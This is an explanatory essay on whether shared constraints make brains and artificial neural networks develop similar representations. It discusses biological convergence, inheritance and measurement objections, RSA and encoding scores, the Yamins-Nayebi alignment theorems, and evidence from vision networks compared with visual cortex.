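# Convergent evolution between human and machine cognition: do shared constraints produce similar internal representations?

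## The argument that shared constraints produce similar minds

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar structures in species whose common ancestor lacked them. Some neuroscientists and computer scientists now apply the idea to minds. They compare brains with artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the connections until the network does some task well. The researchers compare representations, the patterns of activity by which a brain or a network encodes something, such as a word or an image. When a network learns to recognise objects or to continue a text, its representations often come to resemble those recorded from brains, even if its training involved no brain data.

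One explanation for similar representations in brains and neural networks is that both work under similar constraints, meaning limits on which solutions a learning system can reach. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) write that a decade of comparing models with brains suggests convergent evolution as the deeper conclusion, but they warn that it is not obvious how far correlations between the two support it. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) is less cautious and claims "compelling evidence for convergent evolution".

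### Eyes, tails and jets

The standard biological example is the camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Vertebrates have one, and so do squid and octopuses. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* that their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. The two groups therefore evolved camera eyes separately.

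Physics explains much of the similarity between fish and squid eyes. Caltech's teaching page *Fish vs. Cephalopods* notes that both animals have a spherical lens with a short focal length. To focus that tightly in water, a ball of uniform material would need a refractive index (a measure of how strongly it bends light) of 1.67, but the highest known for any biological material is about 1.58. Even a glass ball with the right index would blur the image badly. The only known solution is a lens whose index changes from centre to edge, and both groups have one.

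Vertebrate and squid eyes differ in features that optics does not dictate. In vertebrates, light crosses several layers of retinal cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, whereas in squid it reaches them directly. The vertebrate retina also processes much of the visual signal itself, while the squid's photoreceptors send their fibres straight to a large optic lobe in the brain. Even so, Gavriouchkina and colleagues found molecular support for the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's old idea that the outer part of this lobe does the work of the vertebrate's inner retina. Gene activity can vary even more. Eyes evolved at least nine times among jellyfish and their relatives, and Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes*, found that the genes active in eye-bearing tissue mostly differ from one lineage to the next.

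Sharks and dolphins are the other familiar case. A dolphin is a mammal whose ancestors walked on land, yet its body tapers much like a shark's, which reduces drag. In *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, Motani and Shimada (2023) compared the backbones of four groups of large cruising swimmers: tunas, the shark family that includes the great white, modern whales (which include dolphins) and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs. All four share three features of the vertebrae, one of which is thickness. Their widest vertebra averages 9.1 per cent of the length of the tail stem, compared with 4.9 per cent in the other swimmers in the study.

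All four are vertebrates, though. Squid live in the same water, chase some of the same prey and also have streamlined bodies, but unlike dolphins they propel themselves mainly by squirting water out of their bodies. Caltech's page quotes an estimate by the zoologists O'Dor and Webber that the best squid yet studied uses more than twice the energy of an average fish to go half as fast. A jet throws a small volume of water backwards at high speed, while a tail pushes a large volume slowly. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the jet uses more energy to produce the same push. Presumably a fish's tail would serve a squid better, but an animal with no backbone could not easily evolve one.

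Not all molluscs evolved camera eyes. *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* reports that *Nautilus*, a relative of the squid, has a pinhole eye with no lens or cornea. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* (Yoshida and Ogura, 2011) lists mirror eyes and compound eyes in other molluscs. Two lineages that share a constraint will therefore converge on the same solution only if each starts near enough for small improvements to lead there.

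### The premises

Applied to minds, and pieced together from several statements of it, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The world has regularities, and brains and networks meet many of the same ones in their data.
2. Brains and networks have to solve similar problems with that data, such as telling objects apart or predicting what comes next.
3. Neither has unlimited resources, so neither can simply store everything it meets.
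4. When a problem is hard and resources are short, few solutions work well, and those that do resemble each other inside.
5. Evolution and learning can reach such a solution from where brains start, and training can reach one from where networks start.

Therefore a brain and a network that both do well should have similar representations, as far as the constraints on them overlap.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) give one of the fullest versions of this argument in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*. They begin with the different histories of brains and networks. Natural selection and local changes at synapses shaped the brain under a strict energy limit, while networks owe their structure to an explicit numerical goal and a great deal of computing. Dittrich and Kinne attribute the similar results to the resources needed to handle exceptions. Suppose a system learns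 to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them. It then needs an exception for every cow on a beach, and more exceptions for each new setting. A description of the cow itself takes more resources to learn but holds everywhere. Dittrich and Kinne argue that under limited resources and changing conditions, both brains and networks should end up with the description that holds everywhere.

Dittrich and Kinne also consider the sceptic's reply that brains and vision networks learn similar features simply because they process similar images and do similar tasks. Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the argument, because data and task are themselves constraints. The remaining dispute is whether anything besides data, task and the network's architecture contributes to the similarity. Dittrich and Kinne propose testing this by holding data and architecture fixed, varying the changes of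 condition that the network is exposed to in training, and measuring whether its similarity to the brain changes.

The argument depends most on the claim that hard problems have few good solutions, which is also the claim that the animal evidence leaves least settled. The optics of a ball lens in water permit one known solution, but there are at least two ways to swim fast, and the less efficient one has survived. Yamins and Nayebi have proved a version of the claim for idealised networks, but whether a task is hard enough and a network lean enough has to be established case by case. The same claim is an unstated assumption in arguments about language models, the networks behind chatbots. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) suggests that, because these models perform like humans on many tasks, they may have found solutions to problems that biological systems also face.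 But performance is evidence about a model's internal representations only if few kinds of representation could have produced it.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly the conclusion applies. Supporters of the Platonic representation hypothesis expect all sufficiently capable models to converge on one representation of reality, whereas Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, expect similar representations only where particular constraints overlap.

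### What a language model shares with a person

Constraints fall into three kinds: the statistics of the world, the task, and resources such as energy, memory and time. A language model and a person share some of the statistics and one part of the task. Both have limited resources, but those limits have little else in common.

The statistics are the patterns in the data. Natural images are full of edges, and Bosch and colleagues cite the edge detectors of humans, mice and computer models as a classic case in which the same images and a need to save energy led to the same structure. Language has patterns too, and a model trained on English text encounters many of the same ones as an English speaker. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) points out that a model limited to text cannot learn what words mean in the presence of the things they name, as people do. What it learns about the weight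 of a hammer, for example, comes from the writing of people who have lifted one.

According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), most of a language model's training consists of predicting the text that follows a given passage and adjusting the model's connections to reduce the error. Human listeners anticipate words too, but they also have to reply, decide whether to trust the speaker, and meet practical needs outside the conversation. Text prediction doesn't directly involve any of these other tasks.

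Of the proposed shared constraints, resource limits differ most between brains and networks. Dittrich and Kinne report that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Such pressure underlies efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited capacity devotes most of it to what occurs most often. Some nervous systems operate close to their limits. Certain motion-sensitive neurons in the blowfly, for example, transmit information at up to about 90 per cent of their theoretical maximum rate. Networks also have finite units and computing budgets, but the balance is different, since a language model trains on orders of magnitude more text than any person will encounter. Dittrich and Kinne expect brains to keep most neurons quiet at any moment as a result, and networks to be densely active. A shared limit can shape representations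 in both systems only if it is tight enough to constrain both.

### Copying the answer

Suppose a language model represents *cat* and *dog* as close together and *hammer* as far from both. This may be convergence, where any learner that had to predict facts about cats, dogs and hammers would arrive at the same arrangement. It may also be inheritance, where the model acquired the arrangement from data made by humans. People sorted these things long before they wrote about them, and their writing reflects it. They describe feeding cats and dogs and taking them to the vet, and nobody writes that way about hammers. For language models, inheritance is the most serious rival to convergence because people wrote nearly all of the text the models learn from.

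Biologists face a version of this problem. *Developmental Principles* notes that an apparent convergence may be illusory because the genes involved were already present in a common ancestor. This concern applies to the camera eye. More than 60 per cent of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes, so the two groups evolved their eyes separately but partly from genes they had both inherited.

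*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the plainest version of the objection that language models inherit their similarity to human minds from human text. Human writing is full of analogies, so a system that predicts it well probably needs some grasp of analogy. Nothing suggests that the same system would have begun to think in analogies without that text, as our ancestors did. Its ability is therefore "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) is harder to classify. It attributes the similarity to models building up a model of "(our knowledge of) the world", and the words in brackets turn a description of convergence into one closer to inheritance. The two are hard to separate using text alone.

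The computational linguist Philip Resnik makes the point more forcefully with a thought experiment in which aliens come to Earth and learn to produce language by reading everything humans have ever written. Why would anyone expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours? *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to a set of commentaries, quotes the thought experiment and accepts it as a good one. It responds with evidence more than principle, citing a growing body of work that finds parallels between the representations linguists posit and those that emerge in networks.

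That answer has some force. Text records what people wrote, not the activity of their neurons, so a model that encodes sentences as people do could have inherited the content but developed the encoding independently. Inheritance therefore explains human-like categories and opinions much more easily than human-like internal mechanisms. It is also a weaker objection to the evidence from vision networks, because the edges and shadows in a photograph come from light, whoever took it, although people do choose what to photograph and how to label it.

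### Measuring a likeness

The remaining rival explanation is that the apparent similarity is a measurement artefact, produced by the method of comparison.

A representation inside a network is a list of numbers, and the list for a particular word, number or image is called its embedding. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read directly from a representation. For example, a researcher might train one to tell which words name animals from their embeddings alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the representation. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, call showing that information is present "a very low bar" for an account of what a brain region does.

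Comparing two systems is harder because the units in a network don't correspond in any obvious way to particular neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by testing whether pairs of items that produce similar patterns in one system also do so in the other. It uses only the distances between patterns within each system, so researchers don't have to match neurons to units, as *Representational geometry* explains. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024) uses RSA to compare words across these three kinds of data.

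To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose two recording sites in a brain region respond to *cat* with the activity levels (1, 1), to *dog* with (1, 2) and to *hammer* with (5, 5). Three units of a language model give (10, 20, 30), (12, 21, 32) and (13, 25, 40) for the same words. The raw numbers don't match and the lists differ in length, but we can easily compute the straight-line distance between each pair of patterns within each system.

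| Pair | Distance in the brain region | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| dog–hammer | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| cat–hammer | 5.7 | 11.6 |

RSA then correlates the two columns, usually by rank, so that only the order of the distances counts. Both columns put the pairs in the same order, so the score is a perfect 1. If the model had placed *hammer* nearer to *cat* than to *dog*, the score would have been 0.5. Three items are far too few for a real study, because three distances have only six possible orders and one random ordering in six would match perfectly. *N* items have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distances, so the 92 images that Nili and colleagues use as their demonstration have 4,186.

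Two animals and a tool make an easy test, because almost any system that separates animals from tools will pass it, and adding more items does not remove this problem. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of items matters, using vowels in fifteen languages. The acoustics of vowels are well understood, so they could score each model against a known arrangement. Trained speech and audio models scored about 0.90, untrained networks of the same kinds with random connections scored about 0.50, and simple descriptions of the sound spectrum, which involve no learning, scored about 0.85. The trained models' advantage over these simple descriptions was 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number the same, moved that advantage by 0.146 on average. A score of 0.5 between a model and a brain, reported without such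 baselines, could therefore mean very little. Features that take up a large share of the activity can also dominate the distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns on these grounds that similar representations need not mean similar computations.

Studies of language and the brain often use an encoding score instead, which measures how well a weighted sum of a model's activations predicts recorded brain activity. Researchers give the volunteers and the model the same text, fit the weights by regression on the recordings for part of it, and test the predictions on the rest. Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1. The highest score the noise allows is called the noise ceiling, so a score of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.4 is 75% of the highest possible score. Researchers can estimate the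 ceiling by measuring how well the other volunteers' recordings predict each volunteer's own.

Tests of whether language models match brain activity need test sentences from passages that weren't used in training. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a dummy model that represented only which moments of a recording were close together in time. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike whatever the volunteer is reading. When the test sentences came from the same passages as the training sentences, the dummy predicted brain activity as well as OpenAI's language model GPT2-XL on all three datasets. When whole passages were held out, the dummy's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed clearly above zero.

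Four questions help to distinguish convergence from copying and from artefact. The first is which constraint the two systems shared. The second is what structure followed from it, described in enough detail that a different structure would have counted as a failure. The third is what happened when someone changed the constraint. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports a change of this sort and finds that the correlation with brain activity is specific to models trained on human language. The training data evidently matter, but this finding alone cannot show whether the text acted as a constraint or as something to copy. The fourth is whether the structure affected behaviour, since a network can hold a human-like pattern that the rest of the network never uses. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that a pattern which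 usually occurs with dogs may also appear for a horse in bad light, and that similarity scores cannot settle which of the two it represents. They recommend tracing what the rest of the system does with the pattern.

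## A proof that hard tasks leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the premise about hard problems the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. They picture all possible settings of a network's connections as a landscape in which height stands for performance. If there is only one peak, any system that does the task well must have the features found there. When there are many peaks far apart, a successful system's features depend mostly on chance events in its history.

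A network could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background by measuring how much of the picture is dark, or by looking for corners, and its method would reveal little about how an animal sees. Most such shortcuts fail when the task is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. A harder task then can't have more solutions than an easier one, which they admit is a tautology. They still use it to advise neuroscientists to train and test models on tasks about as demanding as those an animal faces, because a simplified laboratory task may have many solutions that are nothing like the animal's. They also allow that a species may show a single solution because its genes or its development permitted no other. A model that does the same task then won't explain much about the animal.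 The squid's jet is plausibly an example.

But fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, objects that dissimilarity matters, not number, since a few very different solutions leave a system more room to vary than many near-identical ones. Suppose an easy task has ten solutions, nine of them nearly the same and one quite different. Two solutions picked at random will be of different kinds one time in five. If a harder task eliminates eight of the nine, only two solutions remain, and they are of different kinds. So the tautology alone does not establish convergence, which also requires the surviving solutions to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi set out to prove that they are.

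### Matching layers and matching units

The networks in their main theorems consist of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has a sharp bend at zero. Without nonlinearities, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums.

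Two layers are *weakly aligned* if an affine map turns the activity of one into the activity of the other for every input. An affine map multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights and adds constants. It can stretch, rotate and shift a representation but cannot bend it, and here it must also send different patterns to different patterns. Researchers who compute an encoding score look for roughly this kind of match. Two layers are *strongly aligned* if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, with its activity multiplied by some non-zero number. If one vision network has a unit for vertical edges, a strongly aligned network has one too, whereas a weakly aligned network might spread the same information over many units. Edge detectors are the leading example of what the theorems are meant to explain.

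The nonlinearity makes weak alignment a stricter standard than it looks. Suppose a layer of network A has two units, with values *z*₁ and *z*₂ before the ReLU, and the two units in network B's layer have values *z*₁ − *z*₂ and *z*₁ + *z*₂. B's layer is A's layer rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged, so the two are weakly aligned. Here is what the ReLU does to four inputs.

| Input | A before | B before | A after | B after |
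|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

After the ReLU, no affine map turns A's patterns into B's, because A gives (0, 0) for both input 3 and input 4, while B gives a different pattern for each. No affine map turns B's patterns into A's either. Inputs 2, 3 and 4 determine the only possible map, and it sends B's (1, 1) to (0, 1), where A has (1, 0).

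The trouble is that A's output bends where *z*₁ or *z*₂ is zero, while B's bends where *z*₁ equals *z*₂ or −*z*₂, and an affine map can neither remove nor add a bend. If two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, their bends must fall in the same places, which requires their units to match one to one.

This reasoning covers only the units that a network uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs take it to both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. A unit that stays positive throughout the task never bends anything, so nothing forces it to match. Let *d* be the number of units in the layer, and let *m* be the smallest number of used units with which a network of that architecture can do the task to a given standard. Yamins and Nayebi treat *m* as a measure of the task's difficulty. Their first theorem states that if two networks are weakly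 aligned at two successive layers, then at the earlier one

share of aligned units ≥ *m* / *d*.

If the task requires 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the units must match one to one. The other 40 may or may not match. If the task requires all 100, they must all match. If the task requires 60 units and the layer has 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for only 6% of them. A similar proof works for softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, using softplus's curvature instead of ReLU's sharp bend.

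Two real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so the theorem also has a soft version. It accepts pairs of units that match closely instead of perfectly, and it subtracts from *m* the number of units that the error could have misaligned. If the error could have misaligned at most five units, the guarantee in the example drops from 0.6 to 0.55. The number subtracted grows with the square of the error. It also depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi prove to be positive but don't calculate, so nobody can yet calculate the soft bound.

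### Zippering

The first theorem assumes that two networks already agree at neighbouring layers, and there is some evidence that they do. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that had the same training task and the same design, similar to the early network AlexNet, but different random starting weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinearity and much further apart just after it. The next layer's weighted sums then brought them back together.

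Yamins and Nayebi, who both worked on that study, explain the pattern with a second theorem that works backwards from the last layer. Suppose the last layers of two networks are weakly aligned. Each last layer is a weighted sum of bent functions, one for every unit in the layer before. Once the affine map aligns the two sums, they are the same function written in two ways, so every bend in one must also appear in the other. If each unit produces a bend that no other unit in its layer does, we can match the bends and, under some further conditions, the units. The second-to-last layers then match unit by unit, and we can repeat the step one layer further back.

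The requirement that every unit have its own effect on the output is the main part of the theorem's *minimality* condition. It excludes, for example, a pair of units that receive *t* and −*t*. Since ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*) = *t*, the next layer can recover *t* by subtracting one unit's output from the other's. With enough such pairs, an engineer could build a block of layers that leaves its input unchanged, then insert it early in one copy of a network and late in another. The two copies would give identical answers, but their representations would differ at many depths between the two insertion points.

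Minimality rules out most of these constructions. The rest require exact numerical relations between weights, and they form a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a square, which a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting exactly. An extension of the first theorem covers networks with different numbers of layers, where the units in one layer of a shallow network can correspond to units spread over several neighbouring layers of a deeper one.

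Zippering has a soft version too, but here an error can grow on the way back. Write *e* for the mismatch at the last layer, *L* for the most that each step back can multiply it, *k* for the number of steps, and θ for how closely two units must match, where 1 is perfect. In simplified form, with the same *L* at every layer,

share of aligned units ≥ 1 − *e*²*L*²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²*d*).

With invented values of *e* = 0.1, *L* = 2, θ = 0.9 and *d* = 100, the guaranteed share is 0.96 one layer back, 0.84 two layers back and 0.36 three layers back. At four layers the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. If *L* were below 1, the error would shrink and the guarantee would hold all the way to the first layer. Yamins and Nayebi do not estimate *L* for any standard network, though they think it can be done. Until someone does, the strongest evidence that agreement reaches far back is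 the zip pattern, observed in one family of image classifiers.

Yamins and Nayebi had known the exact form of the first theorem for some years and suspected that something like the second was true. They write that the key steps of the second became clear only when they worked with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, which found the right notion of minimality for softplus networks. They checked the final proofs themselves.

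### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which need separate treatment. For each word or piece of a word, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In every block of the network, two branches read the stream in turn and add their results to it. The attention branch has several heads, each of which brings in information from other words. The MLP branch is a short, ordinary network with a nonlinearity in the middle.

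The first theorem applies almost unchanged to the MLP branch, where single units match. In the attention branch, whole heads match. Two matching heads attend to the same words and add the same output, but the numbers inside them may differ, because changing a head's internal coordinates in one place and undoing the change in another doesn't affect what the head does. The result for heads also assumes that no head's work in one network is split among several heads in the other.

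Individual coordinates of the residual stream need not match between networks, since no nonlinearity acts on them directly. In an idealised transformer, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every branch to read and write in the rotated coordinates without changing the computation. Weak alignment still propagates back through the stream, block by block, from the last to the first. This can fail because transformers usually rescale the stream before each branch reads it, a step called LayerNorm, which can hide certain changes from the branch. Yamins and Nayebi construct two blocks whose outputs agree exactly although no affine map relates their inputs, but they argue that this takes specially tuned parameters.

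The distinction between branches and stream helps explain a result that would otherwise count against the theory. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared vision transformers and found them very similar by linear measures, but found little sign that individual coordinates matched. Yamins and Nayebi reply that these tests were run on the residual stream, where the theory predicts no such match. Their reply seems fair, and it commits them to the testable prediction that the matches will appear in the MLP units and attention heads.

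*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examines whether single MLP neurons respond to the same inputs in copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differ only in their random starting weights. Changing only these weights is about the smallest change one can make, so the result gives an idea of how much similarity to expect after larger changes. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons exist and tend to have recognisable meanings. It also notes that earlier studies of neural networks found only limited matching between neurons, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to compare directly. Researchers have found significant agreement between models by first extracting features that may combine several neurons.

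This fits a little awkwardly with a theorem about single units. If the task required most of the MLP units and the copies were closely aligned, neurons should match without any such extraction. Either the task requires too small a share of the units for the theorem to imply much matching, or the alignment is too rough for the soft bound to be informative.

### From the theorem to brains

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is likely to be, "for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, mathematically inevitable". This conclusion depends heavily on whether brains are minimal solutions and whether learning behaves as the theorem requires, which they say are open questions. The theorems also concern artificial networks with particular nonlinearities. The proofs probably extend to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other, but real neurons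 differ from the units in both kinds of network.

Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favoured minimal brains because they need few resources to run. But a brain also has to survive damage. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) refers to the older idea of degeneracy in neural circuits, meaning that structurally different circuits can perform the same function. Biologists consider this a basis of the brain's robustness. Such circuits are a bigger problem for the theorem than exact copies of a unit, because a network could match one circuit and not the other. Exact copies do little harm because the proof can merge them and count the result once, although they do make the layer wider and so reduce the guaranteed share.

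Duplicating units can lower the RSA score between two networks even when every unit in one has an exact match in the other. Suppose a network has one unit that is active at level 1 for *dog* and 0 for *cat* and *hammer*, and another that is active at level 2 for *hammer* and 0 for the others. The distance from *cat* to *dog* is 1, and from *cat* to *hammer* it is 2. Now suppose a second network has the same two units but nine copies of the first. The distance from *cat* to *dog* rises to 3, while *cat* to *hammer* stays at 2. The RSA score between the two networks is 0.5. Electrodes that sample one type of cell more than another would have the same effect.

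Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to stop searching for the one right measure of similarity because, they argue, if a task is hard enough, systems that match on a loose measure will also match on a strict one. Their own analysis shows that this doesn't hold for raw RSA scores, which researchers would first have to correct for duplicate features and others that don't matter to the task.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models can meet the minimality condition despite their enormous number of adjustable weights, because *m* should be compared with the number of units in a layer, not the number of weights. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same units, so a model can have more weights than it needs and still need most of its units. They expect *m*/*d* to be "often not tiny", and they note that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the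 models use the extra units.

I would not put much weight on that last point when comparing a model with a brain, because *m* depends on how well the network has to do the task. Suppose a layer a tenth as wide performs nearly as well. At that slightly lower standard, the task requires at most a tenth of the original units, so the guarantee for the wide layer is at most 0.1. The remaining units could be necessary only for the last small gain in performance. Cao and Yamins thought the approach would work best with networks just large enough for their task, but developers of language models do not size their models that way.

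The zippering proof also assumes that training does not steer networks towards the exceptional settings where the proof fails. These settings have measure zero, so they would be safe to ignore if parameters landed at random, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that training moves parameters in particular directions. They see no immediate reason to expect trouble. However, even a network close to an exceptional setting could be a problem, because *L* could become very large there, making the soft guarantee useless after a layer or two.

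Experiments with small recurrent networks show that an easy task can be solved in several ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks from different random starts on a task in which the context determines which of two signals to add up over time. All of them formed an approximate line attractor, a row of nearly stable states along which a network can hold a running total, but they varied considerably in the details. On other tasks, such as reproducing a time interval, the networks learned distinct types of solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also found that different internal structures can produce the same behaviour, and it cites a working-memory task that some networks solved through the timing of their activity and others through its rate.

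A defender of contravariance can say that these tasks were too easy. Huang and colleagues, whose work Yamins and Nayebi cite, found support for this. When recurrent networks were trained from different random starts, harder tasks made their activity more similar, even as their weights became less similar. But if "too easy" is the answer every time two good solutions differ, no result could count against the principle. The number *m* avoids this problem because it measures difficulty independently of how similar the solutions are. Researchers could estimate *m* by narrowing or pruning a layer until performance drops. Yamins and Nayebi suggest such experiments but have not done them.

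Zippering starts from two final layers that nearly match on every input, including inputs the systems get wrong. This may be the hardest condition to meet in a comparison with brains. Two accurate classifiers trained on the same photographs can come close, but a brain has no obvious final layer, and its visual areas serve reaching, walking and recognising faces as well as naming objects. The tasks of a language model and a person overlap even less.

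Cao and Yamins accept the consequence that systems with different tasks and resources should reach different solutions. Yamins and Nayebi also distinguish their claim from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained on different tasks in the same world. They note that the similarity found between such networks is much lower than between two solutions to the same task.

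## Vision networks and the visual cortex

Edge detectors are the best-supported case of convergence between brains and networks. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) respond to an edge or bar at one orientation in one small part of the visual field. Monkeys and mice have such neurons too. Decades later, computer programs trained on photographs, without any brain recordings, developed similar detectors.

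### Edges from a sparse code

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, cut small patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenery. Their program had to rebuild each patch by adding together features from a stock of 192, using a different amount of each. It adjusted both the amounts and the features to minimise

*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*).

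Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the patch at one pixel, *φ*ᵢ is the *i*th feature, and *a*ᵢ is the amount of it used. The first term sums the squared reconstruction errors over all pixels. The second penalizes the use of features. *S* grows with the size of *a*ᵢ (one version was its absolute value), *σ* sets the scale, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The descriptions with the lowest total use a few features strongly and leave the rest near zero, which makes the code *sparse*.

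Learning alternated between two steps. The program first held the features fixed and found the best amount of each feature for each patch. Then it changed the features slightly to reduce the remaining error over many patches. It also had to keep rescaling the features, because otherwise it could have lowered the penalty just by enlarging the features and shrinking the amounts.

Suppose a patch contains a single edge and one feature matches it exactly. The amounts are then 1 for that feature and 0 for a second one, and the absolute-value penalty is 1. If we rotate the pair of features by 45 degrees, so that each contains part of the edge, both amounts become roughly 0.71. The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty rises to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours particular features over mixtures of them, much as the bend in a ReLU does in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems.

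After training, most of the features were short, oriented stripes of various widths, much like the patterns that excite V1 neurons. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the patches vary most and does not penalize activity, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch. The program learned single pixels when Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial patches made of scattered bright pixels, and gratings when they trained it on patches made of gratings. The stripes therefore depended on the statistics of natural images as well as on the penalty for activity.

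Networks trained only to label objects learn similar filters. The first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this kind of training popular, contains edge detectors at many orientations and some blobs of colour. Its training did not penalise activity, which complicates the energy-saving explanation that Bosch and colleagues repeat. Sparseness is enough to produce edge detectors, but evidently other pressures can too, and the constraint common to all the cases is the images.

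Inheritance is an unlikely explanation here because Olshausen and Field used no labels. But they already knew what V1 receptive fields looked like, and could have abandoned an objective that didn't reproduce them. A feature that researchers described in a network before anyone described it in a brain would be better evidence of convergence.

### Detectors for changes in texture

High-low frequency detectors come close to being such a feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond when fine detail on one side of a small region meets smooth shading on the other. This pattern often occurs in photographs where an object in focus stands against a blurred background, so the units help find the object's boundary. Several other networks had similar units.

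Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023) report a related finding in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. They recorded V1 neurons while mice viewed images, and fitted a network to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to generate sets of images that differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite the same neuron. They then showed these images to the mice and confirmed that they excited the neuron. For many neurons, one part of the visual field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the neighbouring part could contain a texture whose exact position didn't matter. In natural images that strongly excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where coarse and fine detail met.

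The mouse neurons don't exactly match the network's high-low frequency detectors, which don't need a fixed pattern on either side. Ding and colleagues were also searching for whatever the neurons responded to, not for this detector in particular. The match is still impressive. Mice do not sort photographs into categories, which again suggests that natural images matter more than the labelling task at this early stage.

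### Brain-likeness stops rising

Information about an object's identity passes from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex objects such as faces. Nobody has a simple description of what most IT neurons encode, so researchers can't look for a known filter in a network and usually rely on encoding scores instead.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best one explained 48.5 per cent of the variance after correcting for noise. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a network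 trained only to classify objects matched the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Improving computer vision seemed likely to improve models of the brain as well.

That trend has since broken down. Linsley and colleagues examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. The match with IT improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. Networks at that point explained about half of the variance. The match then declined among the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. A second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes, showed the same reversal. The researchers tested hundreds of networks against these recordings, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those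 four, EVA-02, released in 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

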